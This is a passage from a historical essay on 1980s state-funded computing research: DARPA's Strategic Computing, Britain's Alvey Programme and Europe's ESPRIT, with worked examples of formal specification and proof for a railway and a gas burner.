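- DADO, from Columbia University, connected processors in a branching tree to run rule-based expert systems.
- The Connection Machine, from Thinking Machines, had tens of thousands of very simple processors.

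By mid-1986 Squires had 23 projects, which he sorted into four stages, from early theory to commercial production. He meant to end any that made no significant progress in about two years. A failed design could still be useful. Columbia's second machine, Non-Von, went no further than a prototype, but Thinking Machines adopted its method of reading many disks at once.

A National Security Agency project from almost the same time offers a comparison. The agency tried to specify a single supercomputer with a thousand times the performance of a Cray, the leading make, and to have one contractor build it. After delays and rising costs, it cancelled the project in 1988, before construction began.

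DARPA funded a much narrower range of approaches to machine reasoning, where expert systems were the default. These had begun to make money. Digital Equipment Corporation estimated that XCON, which configured its computers, saved it $40 million a year. But each system took years of work. The 475 rules in MYCIN, a medical diagnosis program, had taken twenty person-years to produce. DARPA therefore wanted what Roland and Shiman call a generic expert system, a program with the reasoning machinery already built in, so that users would only have to add knowledge of their own field.

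Ronald Ohlander, the manager for AI, gave this task to Teknowledge, a start-up in northern California. Conway insisted on a second contractor, and Ohlander chose IntelliCorp, a few miles away, which received $1.29 million. Feigenbaum had been given stock in IntelliCorp and a seat on its board, and he advised it to apply. Both companies were pursuing the same idea, so the second contract gave DARPA little protection if the idea was wrong.

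### Explanation without a requirement

Expert systems are interpretable in principle because a person can read their rules, and DARPA paid for some work on interpretability. Kahn's 1982 list of AI capabilities includes "reasoning and explanation", though in the group he planned to start last. The naval system had to explain the options it produced. One of the seven expert-system contracts that Ohlander arranged went to Ohio State University for research on how a program can explain its conclusions.

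But none of the plan's eight criteria for choosing applications was about whether a person could follow or verify a machine's decisions. The criteria included military value, how far an application would drive the development of new technology, a realistic scale, cooperation with all three services and the chances of transferring the results.

DARPA set numerical targets for the size and speed of expert systems, but not for the accuracy of their answers. Existing systems had about 2,000 rules and applied 50 to 100 of them a second. The self-driving vehicle would need about 6,500 rules, applied at 7,000 a second. By the end of the programme, DARPA wanted systems with 30,000 rules, applied at 12,000 a second.

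The demand for reliability came mainly from critics. Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, founded in the same period, objected to weapons that could kill without a person deciding to. Two of its leading members, Severo Ornstein and the AI researcher Terry Winograd, argued that computers were too unpredictable to control nuclear weapons. DARPA's planners had themselves mentioned missile defence as a case where commanders would have to rely almost completely on automated systems. Missile defence soon moved to a separate office, and the criticism of Strategic Computing gradually subsided.

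### The vehicle, the cockpit and the fleet

DARPA wanted the Autonomous Land Vehicle to cross 50 kilometres of open country at up to 60 kilometres an hour, inspect a target and report back. It would have to plan its route, recognise landmarks and avoid obstacles. At top speed, if its software took a second to interpret an image, the vehicle would travel almost 17 metres before it could respond. The planners estimated that the vision system would need 10 to 100 billion instructions a second, when existing machines ran 30 to 40 million. The computer also had to fit into 15 cubic feet and use less than a kilowatt.

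Turk, Morgenthaler and colleagues (1988), who worked on the vehicle's vision system, reported in *VITS* that it had driven up to 4.5 kilometres in public demonstrations, at up to 10 kilometres an hour. That was less than a tenth of the planned distance and a sixth of the planned speed, on a paved road. According to *ARPA and SCI*, an online essay on Roland and Shiman's book, slight differences in the road or scenery confused such vehicles, and software changes regularly made them perform worse. Times Higher Education's *Billion-buck voyage into unknown* (2004), another review, adds changing light and weather to the difficulties and notes that the project had no real customer, since the Army had not committed to the idea. Cooper's theory depended on users to pull the technology forward, but here the pull came mostly from DARPA's own schedule.

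The Pilot's Associate was a more ambitious reasoning system, meant to help pilots with everything from navigation to battle tactics in real time. Monitoring the aircraft's power, electrical and hydraulic systems alone could require processing a hundred times faster than anything then available. DARPA wanted expert systems that by 1993 would run at five times real time, simulating the next 100 seconds of a flight in 20 seconds. An earlier draft of the plan also called for software that understood 500 spoken words in a place as noisy as a cockpit. The managers set up an advisory panel that included F-4, F-15 and F-16 pilots, and began with two contracts to define the system.

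For naval battle management, DARPA planned an expert system with about 20,000 rules, running at 10 billion instructions a second. It would estimate the enemy's forces and the uncertainty of that estimate, propose and simulate strikes, and write the operations plan. The work was divided among separate expert systems, such as FRESH, which dealt with the forces a fleet needed, and OPGEN, which generated operations plans.

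DARPA had hoped to supply a generic expert system for the three applications, but their contractors wrote custom software for each task instead. Roland and Shiman judge that this software was considerably less powerful and versatile than DARPA had envisioned. Speech recognition, for which DARPA ran shared tests, made more progress, but with statistical methods.

### A machine built for AI that found other work

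Danny Hillis, a student at MIT, conceived the Connection Machine to solve a problem in AI, how to search large webs of linked facts. In a conventional computer, a single processor fetches items from memory one after another while most of the memory sits idle. Hillis gave each small section of memory its own processor.

Suppose, for example, that one pixel in a picture has a brightness of 100 and every pixel around it has a brightness of 10. To smooth out the speck, the computer replaces each pixel's brightness with the average of its own and its four nearest neighbours', so the bright pixel becomes (100 + 10 + 10 + 10 + 10) ÷ 5 = 28. A conventional computer does this one pixel at a time. The full Connection Machine had 65,536 processors, one for each pixel in a 256 × 256 picture, and they all carried out the same instruction at the same time.

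In 1984 DARPA agreed to pay $3 million for a version with a quarter of those processors. Thinking Machines used the award to raise another $16 million from private investors. It finished the smaller machine on 15 May 1985, six weeks early, and the full-size machine by the end of the year. Hillis had kept the risk low by using simple chips that needed no special cooling.

By the summer of 1987 the company had sold a dozen machines, about half of them to DARPA. Its revenue reached $92 million in 1992, but its annual profit never exceeded $1 million. Many customers found the machines hard to program, and Roland and Shiman believe that many machines stood idle in laboratories for lack of software.

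Some of the machine's early successes, such as simulating the flow of fluids for scientists, had little to do with AI. DARPA had at first told its contractors to leave out floating-point hardware, which speeds up scientific arithmetic, because AI did not need it and the agency did not want to antagonise the makers of supercomputers. In 1987 Squires drafted a plan that reversed this policy and aimed for a computer that could perform a trillion floating-point operations a second.

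### Did one planner repay the investment?

Defenders of the programme often point to DART, software that helped the American military plan its logistics for the first Gulf War. *ARPA and SCI* cites Roland and Shiman as saying that DART saved the Defense Department more than all of Strategic Computing had cost. The essay also quotes Victor Reis, DARPA's director at the time, who makes a bolder claim in the article Roland and Shiman cite, Hedberg's *DART* (2002). He says that within a few months DART had repaid all of the agency's investment in AI over 30 years.

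These are two different sums. Strategic Computing's $1 billion included chips and computers as well as AI, whereas Reis meant only three decades of AI research. Reis led DARPA from April 1990 to June 1991, so he was well placed to hear about DART's results, but he was also judging his own agency's work. Testing either claim would require an estimate of what the same movements would have cost with the old planning methods, and the claim as quoted includes none. *ARPA and SCI* also suggests that a large saving may mainly reflect the cost of war, or how inefficient earlier military planning was. DART is good evidence that AI software could be useful in a real operation, but the payback is still an official's assertion.

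### How the layers came apart

The plan depended on each layer delivering what the next one needed, but problems began almost immediately. In 1984 Cooper moved gallium arsenide, the main microelectronics project, to the new missile-defence office and put the applications in a separate office from the research meant to support them. Conway, Cooper and Kahn had all left by the autumn of 1985, and between February 1985 and June 1986 Strategic Computing did not exist as a separate programme within DARPA. Later managers had their own ideas about how to run it. Roland and Shiman count at least eight attempts to impose a management scheme.

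Delays in one layer also held up the layers above it. Monarch, BBN's successor to the Butterfly, needed very fine chip features that DARPA's chip-making service delivered years late. Costs rose too, and BBN ended the project in 1989.

The expert systems had a deeper problem. In a 1992 encyclopedia article, Frederick Hayes-Roth, a co-founder of Teknowledge, conceded that rule-based systems still had no theory that would let them grow "without loss of intelligibility of performance". Jack Schwartz, a mathematician, had a low opinion of expert systems' prospects when he took over DARPA's computing office in November 1987, and he ended the contracts with IntelliCorp and Teknowledge. DARPA was also exploring other approaches by then, and it studied neural networks in 1988.

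Hayes-Roth's admission matters to anyone who hopes to make AI checkable by writing it as rules. The citizenship program from Imperial College London was readable because a user could open each step and compare it with a section of the Act. In a system of 20,000 rules taken from naval experts, a reader could still understand any single rule, but would struggle to predict how they would all interact and would have no statute to compare them with. DARPA asked for systems up to fifteen times the size of existing ones, but had no target for how well people should be able to follow them.

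From about 1990 the programme was absorbed into a larger federal effort in high-performance computing, which focused on networks and supercomputers for scientific calculation. Squires's group kept much the same strategy for parallel machines but replaced machine intelligence with a new set of goals called "grand challenges".

### Bad management or bad timing

Roland and Shiman conclude that DARPA failed to connect the parts of its system and never achieved the machine intelligence it had promised, despite some remarkable technical successes. *ARPA and SCI* gives less weight to the managers. It argues that expert systems and autonomous vehicles failed because the problems were too hard for the methods and computers of the time, and that no reorganisation could have changed this.

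Later events mostly support that argument, though in different ways for different technologies. Self-driving vehicles eventually worked after decades of progress in computing and vision, and *ARPA and SCI* connects DARPA's slow prototypes to the races it held in the 2000s and to today's robotaxis. Rule-based expert systems, by contrast, still did not scale once they had the faster computers they had lacked, so more time or better coordination would probably not have saved them.

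Kahn decided in 1983 that the field was ripe, a judgement that is easy to fault in hindsight. But by December 1984 two members of a Defense Science Board panel, Frederick Brooks and Robert Everett, already doubted that AI was as ready as DARPA supposed. Brooks thought the plan favoured "the glamorous and speculative at the expense of the do-able" and recommended powerful microcomputers, which the market was already improving. DARPA had started the programme by then, and their doubts appeared deep inside a generally favourable report.

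Times Higher Education calls the programme a failure overall, while Issues in Science and Technology considers that label misleading because military technology can take 15 or 20 years to reach the field and the programme's goals kept changing. The best evidence of lasting capacity is in the programme's lower layers, infrastructure and hardware. MOSIS, the chip-making service, let researchers submit designs electronically and receive working chips within about two months for a few hundred dollars. It handled 1,880 projects in 1989, and its users included designers of influential processors. However, DARPA had started MOSIS before Strategic Computing, so the programme expanded the service but did not originate it. Squires's projects also showed that engineers could build and sell computers with thousands of processors.

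DARPA's most influential computing work of the period, on what became the internet, took no money from Strategic Computing. Barry Leiner, who managed the internet work, already had enough funding and worried that the programme's large budget would attract political attention.

Strategic Computing therefore left behind mostly equipment and skills that suited any method. Faster chips and parallel machines were as useful for training neural networks as for running expert systems, and in time they helped neural networks far more.

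## Britain's Alvey Programme: expert systems and formal methods, 1982–1991

Alarm about Japan led Britain to start the Alvey Programme in 1983, much as it led Congress to pay for Strategic Computing. But Alvey's planners also named formal methods as an area to develop, so the programme comes closer than the Japanese or American one to a deliberate public attempt at verifiable software.

The Alvey Programme was an odd one for Margaret Thatcher's government to approve, because the Conservatives had won the 1979 election promising to intervene less in industry. Sir Keith Joseph, their first industry secretary, had argued in opposition that governments cannot identify winners in advance, that winners don't need taxpayers' money, and that "losers waste it". In *Policy-Making in Information Technology*, Keliher (1987) used 61 interviews to reconstruct how the government came to back a few chosen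 technologies.

### From Tokyo to Downing Street

In September 1981 the Science and Engineering Research Council planned to cut its microelectronics research by a quarter over five years, which prompted the first push for what became the Alvey Programme. Laurence Clarke of the electronics company GEC, who chaired one of the council's committees, and David Thomas of the council's Rutherford Appleton Laboratory decided to fight the cut by proposing a national programme so large that it would need new money.

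Meanwhile, two AI researchers, Donald Michie and Robert Kowalski, were lobbying the council to support "intelligent knowledge-based systems", or IKBS, a new name for artificial intelligence. The old name had lost credibility since 1973, when the mathematician Sir James Lighthill published a sceptical report on the field for the council's predecessor. Public support for British AI research then shrank, and the field came to be seen as fanciful and commercially unpromising.

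In October 1981 a British delegation attended the Tokyo conference that launched the Fifth Generation project, and returned convinced that the Japanese were serious. In January 1982 its members joined Clarke and other researchers and officials for a four-day workshop at Abingdon, near Oxford. They proposed a £250 million programme with IKBS as its "single focus", and wanted the state to fund long-range research in full.

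Industry then took over the plan. The Department of Industry appointed a committee under John Alvey of British Telecom. The committee had no university member until after its first meeting. It kept the workshop's main technologies but raised the total budget to about £350 million, cut IKBS research from £30 million to £26 million and increased software engineering from £30 million to £70 million. Keliher attributes the software engineering increase to a trade in which the chip makers kept the largest budget and the software companies got almost as much, though the two camps never agreed. The software engineering budget, which would fund formal methods, was therefore the result of bargaining at least as much as of any argument about correctness.

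Ministers and their advisers could not judge the technical choices, so they argued about money and staff. Treasury officials applied what they called the "Red Jelly Test", replacing the name of a technology with "red jelly" and checking whether the case for funding it still read as well. If it did, the department had given no reason to prefer that technology to any other. The Alvey proposal apparently passed, although the committee's report contained no cost-benefit analysis.

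The committee had asked the state to pay 90 per cent of the cost of industrial research whose results everyone would share, and 50 per cent of the rest. Treasury officials thought that holding the average to 60 per cent would be a good result. Thatcher insisted on "fifty or nothing", which reduced the state's share from about £250 million to £200 million and left industry to find £150 million. The Department of Industry supplied £110 million, the research council £50 million and the Ministry of Defence £40 million. Many small software firms could not afford their half and stayed out. Thatcher also wanted "one man and a girl" to run the programme. According to one of Keliher's sources, the director, Brian Oakley, obtained about thirty staff from the three funders without her knowledge.

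The government announced the programme on 28 April 1983 and justified collaboration by saying that the task was "beyond the resources of any single enterprise" (Hansard, 1983). Ministers could also say that industry had chosen the technologies. One former civil servant told Keliher that the government was happy for an industry to have a strategy as long as officials did not have to write it. The companies that wrote the Alvey strategy also received much of the money, and GEC, Plessey and the computer maker ICL got the most.

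Keliher compares the committee's plan with spending up to June 1987, including an estimate of industry's share:

| Area | Planned in 1982 (£ million) | To June 1987 (£ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and tools for designing them | 115 | 132 |
| Software engineering | 70 | 54 |
| Large demonstrators | 58 | 43 |
| Interfaces between people and machines | 44 | 48 |
| Knowledge-based systems | 26 | 51 |
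| Communications | 19 | 5 |
| Education | 20 | none listed |

Spending on knowledge-based systems was almost twice the planned amount. Ringrose (1994), in *The Bureaucratic Imperative*, gives two reasons. First, the accounts included new computer architectures under that heading. Second, academics in the field submitted good proposals on time while the big chip companies were slow, so the directors, who feared losing unspent money, moved some of it to the academics.

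### What a formal specification does

The software engineering planners wanted to turn programming from a craft into a branch of engineering. One reason was that software could account for three quarters of the lifetime cost of a large custom-built system. Their long-term goal was an "Information Systems Factory", a complete set of tools for producing reliable software. According to Ringrose, the work had four strands: programming environments, formal methods, reliability measurement, and AI to help software engineers.

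*The Development and Deployment of Formal Methods in the UK* (Jones and Thomas, 2022) defines formal methods as the use of mathematically precise notations to specify systems and reason about them. Two such notations were prominent in Britain. VDM, the Vienna Development Method, came from an IBM laboratory in Austria, and Cliff Jones was one of its creators. The French computer scientist Jean-Raymond Abrial and a group at Oxford University developed Z. Both describe a system as mathematical objects, such as sets and tables, and the operations that change them.

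Take a railway line divided into sections, with software that must never let two trains into the same section. In plain words, a specification might read:

> State: the table `position` gives each train's section.
>
> Invariant: no two trains are ever in the same section.
>
> Operation: `move(t, s)` sends train t into section s.
> - Before the move, t is in the table and no train is in s.
> - After the move, the table gives s as t's section and is unchanged for every other train.

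In Z, the last condition becomes `position' = position ⊕ {t? ↦ s?}`. The prime marks the table after the move, the question marks label the inputs, and ⊕ replaces the old entry with the new one.

This describes what a move must achieve but not how a program should do it. Engineers can already prove that `move` always preserves the invariant. If the invariant holds before a move, any two trains start in different sections. If neither of them is t, both stay where they were, so they are still in different sections. If one of them is t, it is now in s, while the other is in its old section, which cannot be s because s was empty. The proof covers any number of trains and sections, which testing could never do. If the author had forgotten to require that s be empty, the proof would have failed in the second case and shown exactly which check was missing.

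Programmers must then write the code and prove that it turns every permitted "before" into the required "after", which usually takes far more work than the first proof. The specification may also misdescribe the railway. This one puts each train in exactly one section, but a train crossing a boundary is in two, so the proof does not show that its rear carriages are safe.

The builders of knowledge-based systems worked with less exact material. Their stated aim was to handle "codes of practice, rules of thumb and even 'best guesses'". People can read such rules but seldom have a specification to prove them against. Alvey therefore funded interpretable programs and provable programs under separate headings.

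By November 1985 the government expected the software projects to produce many kinds of prototypes, including "tools to support formal methods of specification", according to a ministerial answer in Hansard (1985). The researchers never built the Information Systems Factory, but Ringrose reports several successes in formal methods and programming environments, which kept Britain at the leading edge of both.

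Companies had trouble using the results because they were acutely short of people with the right skills. Universities and polytechnics accounted for 109 of the 204 participants in the software engineering projects, and only 45 of those 109 were in projects with an industrial partner.

The demand that did exist came mainly from defence and telecommunications. One academic told Keliher that commercial users above all needed software they could adapt, whereas the military needed software that was "safe and secure". A senior figure in the software industry thought the technology, as it then stood, would be of very little use to a bank. The Ministry of Defence had a more direct interest, and its laboratory at Malvern was designing VIPER, a microprocessor whose design was meant to be formally verified. A method whose main benefit is certainty will appeal first to the buyers who suffer most from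 errors, and few of them were in Britain's civilian market in the 1980s.

### Benefit rules and other demonstrations

The IKBS directorate funded 103 projects, 49 of them purely academic. It also ran a "journeyman" scheme, which sent company employees to the Turing Institute in Glasgow or to Imperial College London for six months to work on problems that mattered to their employers. By May 1987 the scheme had trained 36 people from 29 organisations.

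The most expensive project was Flagship, at £16 million, in which ICL, Plessey, Imperial College and Manchester University designed a parallel computer for declarative languages, the family that includes Prolog. The most visible commercial success was POPLOG, a programming system with more than 600 licensed sites worldwide, but Sussex University had created it before the programme began, and Alvey contributed only improvements. One Alvey official admitted that British researchers still ended up buying American tools such as KEE, made by IntelliCorp, the California company that DARPA had also supported.

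Some of the damage was self-inflicted. For patriotic reasons, Oakley bought researchers a new and untried GEC computer, the Series 63, in bulk, and later called it "an expensive mistake". In *The Alvey Programme*, a review of the book Oakley wrote with the journalist Kenneth Owen, Ostler (1990) complains that the book does not estimate the money or working time lost.

The large demonstrators were supposed to show that the technologies worked in realistic use. One of them continued the work that had produced the British citizenship program. ICL and Logica, a software company, worked with the Department of Health and Social Security and three universities, including Imperial College, to put the rules and practices of the benefits system into linked knowledge bases. The project's budget was £7 million over five years, half of it from Alvey. Like nationality law, the benefits system suited rule-based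 reasoning because many of its rules were already written down.

The team showed part of the system in Oxford in July 1987. Its leader, Charlie Foreman, hoped that people would one day use machines in libraries and supermarkets to find out what they were entitled to. Some of the department's staff saw the system as a threat to their jobs. When Keliher finished writing that November, the system was still a demonstration.

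The other demonstrators had mixed results. Plessey led a project to build a word processor that took dictation, but withdrew in 1987, saying that it could not raise money from investors, lacked marketing skills and had no computer powerful enough to run the system. Ringrose considers ANSA the most successful demonstrator. ANSA was a common design for networks of computers from different manufacturers, and had no special connection with expert systems or proof.

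### What the evaluators could measure

By 1986, before most projects had finished, the programme's own monitoring officers had rated 185 industrial projects. They judged progress to be good or excellent in 73 per cent of the software engineering projects and in the same share of the knowledge-based ones. They gave equally high ratings for exploitation, meaning the commercial use of results, to only 39 per cent of the software engineering projects and 26 per cent of the knowledge-based ones.

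Evaluators from the universities of Sussex and Manchester carried out the official evaluation while the programme was still running. *Real-time evaluation and the management of mission-oriented research* (Guy and Georghiou, 1989) describes this approach. It let the evaluators warn in October 1987 that research teams were already breaking up and that much of the benefit could be lost as a result. They published their final report in 1991. The National Audit Office's *The Alvey Programme for Advanced Information Technology* (1988), a value-for-money report to Parliament, came out three months before the programme's scheduled end, too soon to judge products that might take years to reach customers.

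Firm evidence on the use of expert systems was also hard to get. In *Expert systems in UK business*, the consultants D'Agapeyeff and Hawkins set out to update a survey prepared for Alvey in 1984, but companies had become so secretive about their projects that the two could offer only impressions.

Collaboration won the warmest praise. The programme's 198 projects involved 115 companies, often working with direct competitors. Only three of Keliher's interviewees criticised the principle of collaboration. Stansell, in *Alvey Provides Model for Collaboration*, expected it to continue after the programme ended and credited Alvey with attracting leading scientists back to Britain. One industrialist estimated that the number of specialists able to do such work had grown from 700 or 800 at the start to at least 2,000 by 1986.

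### The plan that ministers set aside

In 1986 a committee under Sir Austin Bide, the head of the drug company Glaxo, drew up plans for a successor to the Alvey Programme. Unlike Alvey's committee, it included computer users, such as Barclays Bank and the supermarket chain Sainsbury's. It proposed spending more than £1 billion over five years, £425 million of it from the government. About half of the total would go to research and the rest to applications that suppliers and users would develop together.

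Ministers received the report in November 1986 but made no decision before the general election of June 1987. Lord Young and Kenneth Clarke then took over the Department of Trade and Industry. Young wanted less government involvement in industry, and both men delayed a decision. At the Alvey conference in July, Clarke said that companies should pay more as research came closer to the market. Oakley supported this with reservations, and warned against assuming that a successful programme must continue.

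The new ministers preferred to put their research money into ESPRIT, the European Community's programme. Officials turned their attention there too, and some of them also wanted to end Alvey's independence because its directorate had taken over their budgets and ignored their procedures. In November 1987 the department put a career civil servant, Timothy Walker, in charge of the directorate and made it an ordinary division. Ostler puts the successor to Alvey at less than £60 million over three years, compared with £200 million over five for Alvey itself, which is at most half as much a year.

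### Was research money the wrong tool?

Oakley later argued in *Look Back in Alvey* that support for research and development cannot build a high-technology industry unless companies also have good conditions for investing in the results. He granted that Alvey had produced few commercially successful products and blamed Britain's high interest rates in particular.

Plessey's trouble raising money for its dictation machine fits this explanation, but GEC's case does not. GEC received more from Alvey than any other company, and a Treasury official described it as "sitting on a cash mountain". Yet in August 1987 it abandoned several of its Alvey chip projects because it did not know what the government would do next. Cheaper loans would not have supplied the missing software engineers either. Oakley had run the programme, so he also had an interest in finding the cause outside it.

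His point about markets is stronger, but it is partly a criticism of the programme's own design. At the committee's first meeting, John Alvey tried to start from what customers might buy, but after about an hour he gave up and agreed to talk about technologies. Ostler argues that the resulting structure suited academics better than managers, who needed to know how to use new techniques as well as how to invent them.

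The Bide plan would have directly tested Oakley's argument in the case of formal methods. One of its eight specimen projects was "provably safe software for railway signalling", with users as partners from the start. That would have given the researchers a civilian customer with a strong reason to pay for proof. Ministers set the plan aside before anyone could find out whether such customers would keep using the method.

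## Europe's ESPRIT: shared research across many methods, 1984–1998

British ministers preferred ESPRIT, the European Strategic Programme for Research and Development in Information Technology, to a successor for Alvey. ESPRIT funded work on chips, office software, factory automation, expert systems and mathematical proof, without giving priority to any one method. Its main condition was that companies from different countries did the work together.

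### Twelve companies and the Commission

Europe's computer makers had tried to work together before. Six of them formed a consortium in 1969 to supply computers for European space research, and Siemens, Philips and the French company CII started a joint product line in 1973. Both ventures soon collapsed. *The European Response* (Jowett and Rothwell, 1986) reports that the European Community's trade in information technology went from a surplus of 1.7 billion ECU (the Community's unit of account, a forerunner of the euro) in 1975 to a deficit of 5 billion in 1984. European manufacturers supplied only 40 per cent of their home market.

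Étienne Davignon, the commissioner for industry, led the campaign for a response, according to *Collaborative R&D, European Style* in Issues in Science and Technology. At the end of 1981 the European Commission brought together the twelve largest companies in the field, among them Siemens, Philips, Olivetti, Bull, ICL and GEC. Salén and Ballor's *Business Forums and Industrial Policy* describes such groups as business elites that policymakers organised to act as their consultants. The "Big Twelve" also took part in 70 per cent of the 36 pilot projects for which the Commission signed contracts in 1983.

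ESPRIT confined itself to pre-competitive research, which Duarte places between basic and industrial research. In practice, the term covered whatever rival companies would agree to do together. Ledeboer (1992), in *The ESPRIT of a European R&D network*, adds that the limit had a legal reason, since joint work closer to the market might have broken the Community's rules against cartels. Twelve rivals were unlikely to agree on one design that favoured some of them, so relying on their agreement made a single large bet on the Japanese model improbable from the start.

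The Community normally paid half the cost of a project, which had to include at least two companies from different member states. Each year the Commission consulted industry, users and scientists, then drafted a work programme with a committee of two representatives from each state. It published an open call for proposals, which expert groups judged. No official in Brussels could choose projects personally, the way DARPA's managers did.

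Duarte gives the division of money from the calls of 1983 to 1985:

| Area | Million ECU | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Microelectronics | 166.2 | 24.5% |
| Advanced information processing | 150.4 | 22.2% |
| Office systems | 143.6 | 21.2% |
| Software technology | 126.9 | 18.7% |
| Computer-integrated manufacturing | 90.6 | 13.4% |

These projects used up almost the whole five-year allocation, so the second phase came early. The later phases changed the programme's direction as well as its size:

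| Phase | Years | Community budget (million ECU) | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1984–1987 | 750 | |
| Second | 1987–1991 | 1,600 | Basic research, including AI and cognitive science; full funding for universities; more prototypes |
| Third | 1990–1994 | 1,532 | A microprocessor initiative; money set aside for spreading results |
| Fourth | 1994–1998 | 2,057 | Users in projects; support for adopting technology |

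### Many small bets

ESPRIT's first phase alone cost more than the whole Fifth Generation project, but supported 226 projects in some 30 fields. The Community gave each project about 3 million ECU on average.

Spreading the money across methods protected ESPRIT against being wrong about any one of them. When commercial processors caught up with ICOT's logic machines, most of that project's hardware lost its purpose. ESPRIT could lose a line of research and still have dozens of others. It also funded methods that its planners had not made central. In 1992 the Commission reported basic research on logic programming, and two years later CORDIS's *ESPRIT Report 1993/94* listed a "neuro-computer" that Siemens had developed from another ESPRIT project.

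But a project of a few million ECU could supply only one or two of the parts a new paradigm needs, such as a language or a machine to run it. ICOT could order its engineers to write an operating system in its own logic language, while the Commission had no comparable power over its contractors. It funded a specification language meant to unify several earlier ones, then funded a separate group that used some of those earlier languages and invented its own logic. Both decisions were defensible as research, but together they did little to give European industry a common way of proving software correct.

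### KADS: describing expertise before coding it

Builders of early expert systems typically interviewed a specialist and typed in rules as they went. According to CORDIS, the aim of KADS (Knowledge Acquisition and Design Support) was for developers to work more systematically, producing knowledge-based systems to a specification and by a controllable process, like any other software.

To build a program that finds faults in a water pump with KADS, developers would first choose a template for diagnosis from the project's library of "interpretation models". The program might observe a symptom, list its possible causes, work out what else each cause would produce, then test for those effects and discard the causes that don't fit. The developers would then ask a mechanic for the knowledge that each step needs. If the mechanic had explained how a filter gets blocked but not what else the blockage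 would do to the pump, the developers would see the gap before anyone wrote code. Separate models described how the program would work with its users and how the developers would turn the design into software.

The project produced a set of software tools called Shelley and tried the method in 11 experiments, at least one of which was paid work for a British client. According to CORDIS, IBM and Arthur Andersen were adopting KADS as their standard, and a British government computing agency was basing its own method on it.

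A second project, KADS-II, developed the method into CommonKADS and added a formal language, ML2, for stating the models exactly. Steels and Lepape (1993) reviewed KADS-II and six other ESPRIT projects in *Knowledge engineering in Esprit*. On the CommonKADS website, the method's promoters call it Europe's de facto standard. Whether or not it was, the method did outlast its funding. MIT Press published a textbook in December 1999, and universities taught from it. The designers had also adopted the diagrams of UML, a notation software engineers already used, so a company could take up the method without first committing to expert systems.

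KADS partly solved a problem that had troubled DARPA's contractors, whose systems became harder to follow as they grew. It made large systems more interpretable by giving every rule a place in a readable plan. It did much less to help verify them, because the plan came from the same specialist as the rules. If a mechanic was wrong about pumps, the program could follow the plan perfectly and still give the wrong diagnosis.

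### RAISE: proof as an option

RAISE, the Rigorous Approach to Industrial Software Engineering, grew out of a successful Danish project to develop a compiler for the programming language Ada. Dansk Datamatik Center, a research centre that ten Danish organisations founded in 1979, used VDM to develop the compiler. *Dansk Datamatik Center* (Bjørner, Gram and colleagues, 2011), a history by people who had worked there, reports that the team finished on time and less than 20 per cent over budget. The team wrote formal specifications at every stage but proved nothing formally. In 1985 the centre joined ABB and the British companies ICL and STL in an ESPRIT project to build a successor to VDM that could also handle systems that do many things at once.

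The project produced a specification language, a set of tools and a development method based on refinement. In the railway example from the Alvey years, the specification said that a table gives each train's section. A later, more concrete design might store the same information as a list of sections, each marked empty or occupied by a named train. The developers must show that moving a train in the list always has the same effect as moving it in the table. One RAISE tool lists what must be proved, another proves the easy items automatically, and a proof editor helps people with the rest.

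RAISE let developers choose whether to prove each step, argue for it informally or leave it to testing. That made the method easier for a company to try, but a buyer could not tell from the label "developed with RAISE" whether anyone had proved anything.

ICL and ABB used the tools, and the partners tested the language on the control system of an X-ray telescope. The founding centre's members were less interested. Bjørner and colleagues say that RAISE was too ambitious to be immediately useful to those members. They also say that the centre failed to persuade major Danish companies of the benefits of formal methods, and that it "did not try very much". The centre closed after almost ten years, and the Danish software company CRI took over the work.

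ESPRIT then paid for a follow-up called LaCoS, in which companies used RAISE on real products. According to the project's description in CORDIS, industry "still needs evidence that formal methods can be used in large applications". *Introduction to formal methods and experiences from the LaCoS and Orsted projects* (Pedersen, 1997) provides some of that evidence. It describes how CRI used RAISE as its main method for making sure the Danish Ørsted satellite's on-board software, about 60,000 lines of Ada, functioned correctly.

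Matra Transport, a French maker of metro systems, also took part in LaCoS. Its most important customer was the Paris transport operator RATP. *25 years of formal methods at RATP* (Bonvoisin, 2017) reports that RATP had paid to develop tools for a rival formal method, B, and in 1995 required Matra to use B for the safety software of a new metro line. RATP's order therefore decided which method Matra used, even though years of subsidised trials had made RAISE available to the company.

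RAISE survives mainly in universities. RAISE Tools' *The RAISE specification language, method, and tools* records that a United Nations institute in Macau developed a new tool set between 1998 and 2008, and that it was later extended at the Technical University of Denmark. Former staff of the Danish centre also used a lighter version of formal methods in European space and American defence projects.

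### ProCoS: a tower of proofs

RAISE could connect a specification to a program, but a faulty compiler can turn a correct program into incorrect machine code. The ProCoS ("Provably Correct Systems") project set out to prove every link from the requirements down to the hardware. Bowen, Fränzle and colleagues (2026) tell its history as participants in *Experiences from the European ProCoS Projects*.

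The idea came from Texas, where a company called Computational Logic had proved a "stack" of translations from a small programming language down to logic gates. Its proofs relied on a theorem-proving program that nobody had verified. Tony Hoare of Oxford and Dines Bjørner, a founder of the Danish centre, wanted to start higher, with the requirements, and to rest the whole structure, which they called a tower, on mathematics that people had fully worked out. Universities in Denmark, Germany and Britain worked on it from 1989 to 1995 with ESPRIT basic research money.

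One of their case studies was a gas burner. Gas may escape briefly before the flame catches, but too much of it is dangerous. A typical requirement is that in any period of at least 60 seconds, gas may leak for no more than a twentieth of the time. If ℓ is the length of the period and ∫Leak the total time for which gas leaks during it, the requirement is:

> if ℓ ≥ 60, then ∫Leak ≤ ℓ/20

A programmer can't code this directly, but can follow two simpler rules:

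1. No leak lasts more than 1 second.
2. At least 30 seconds pass between one leak and the next.

These rules guarantee the requirement for every period of at least 60 seconds. Suppose a period of length ℓ contains n leaks. The n − 1 gaps between them take at least 30(n − 1) seconds, so n is at most ℓ/30 + 1. Each leak lasts at most a second, so ∫Leak is also at most ℓ/30 + 1. If the period lasts at least 60 seconds, then 1 is at most ℓ/60, so ∫Leak is at most ℓ/30 + ℓ/60, which equals ℓ/20, as required.

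The next proof would show that the control program obeys the two rules, and the one after that would show that the compiler preserves the program's behaviour, including its timing. The group in Kiel verified the translation of an extended version of Occam, the language of the British Transputer processor, into the processor's machine code. The group also considered how to trust the compiler that compiles the compiler. Proofs about the program don't help if the burner's flame detector fails, so other members developed a way to calculate the probability that a system with unreliable parts meets its requirement.

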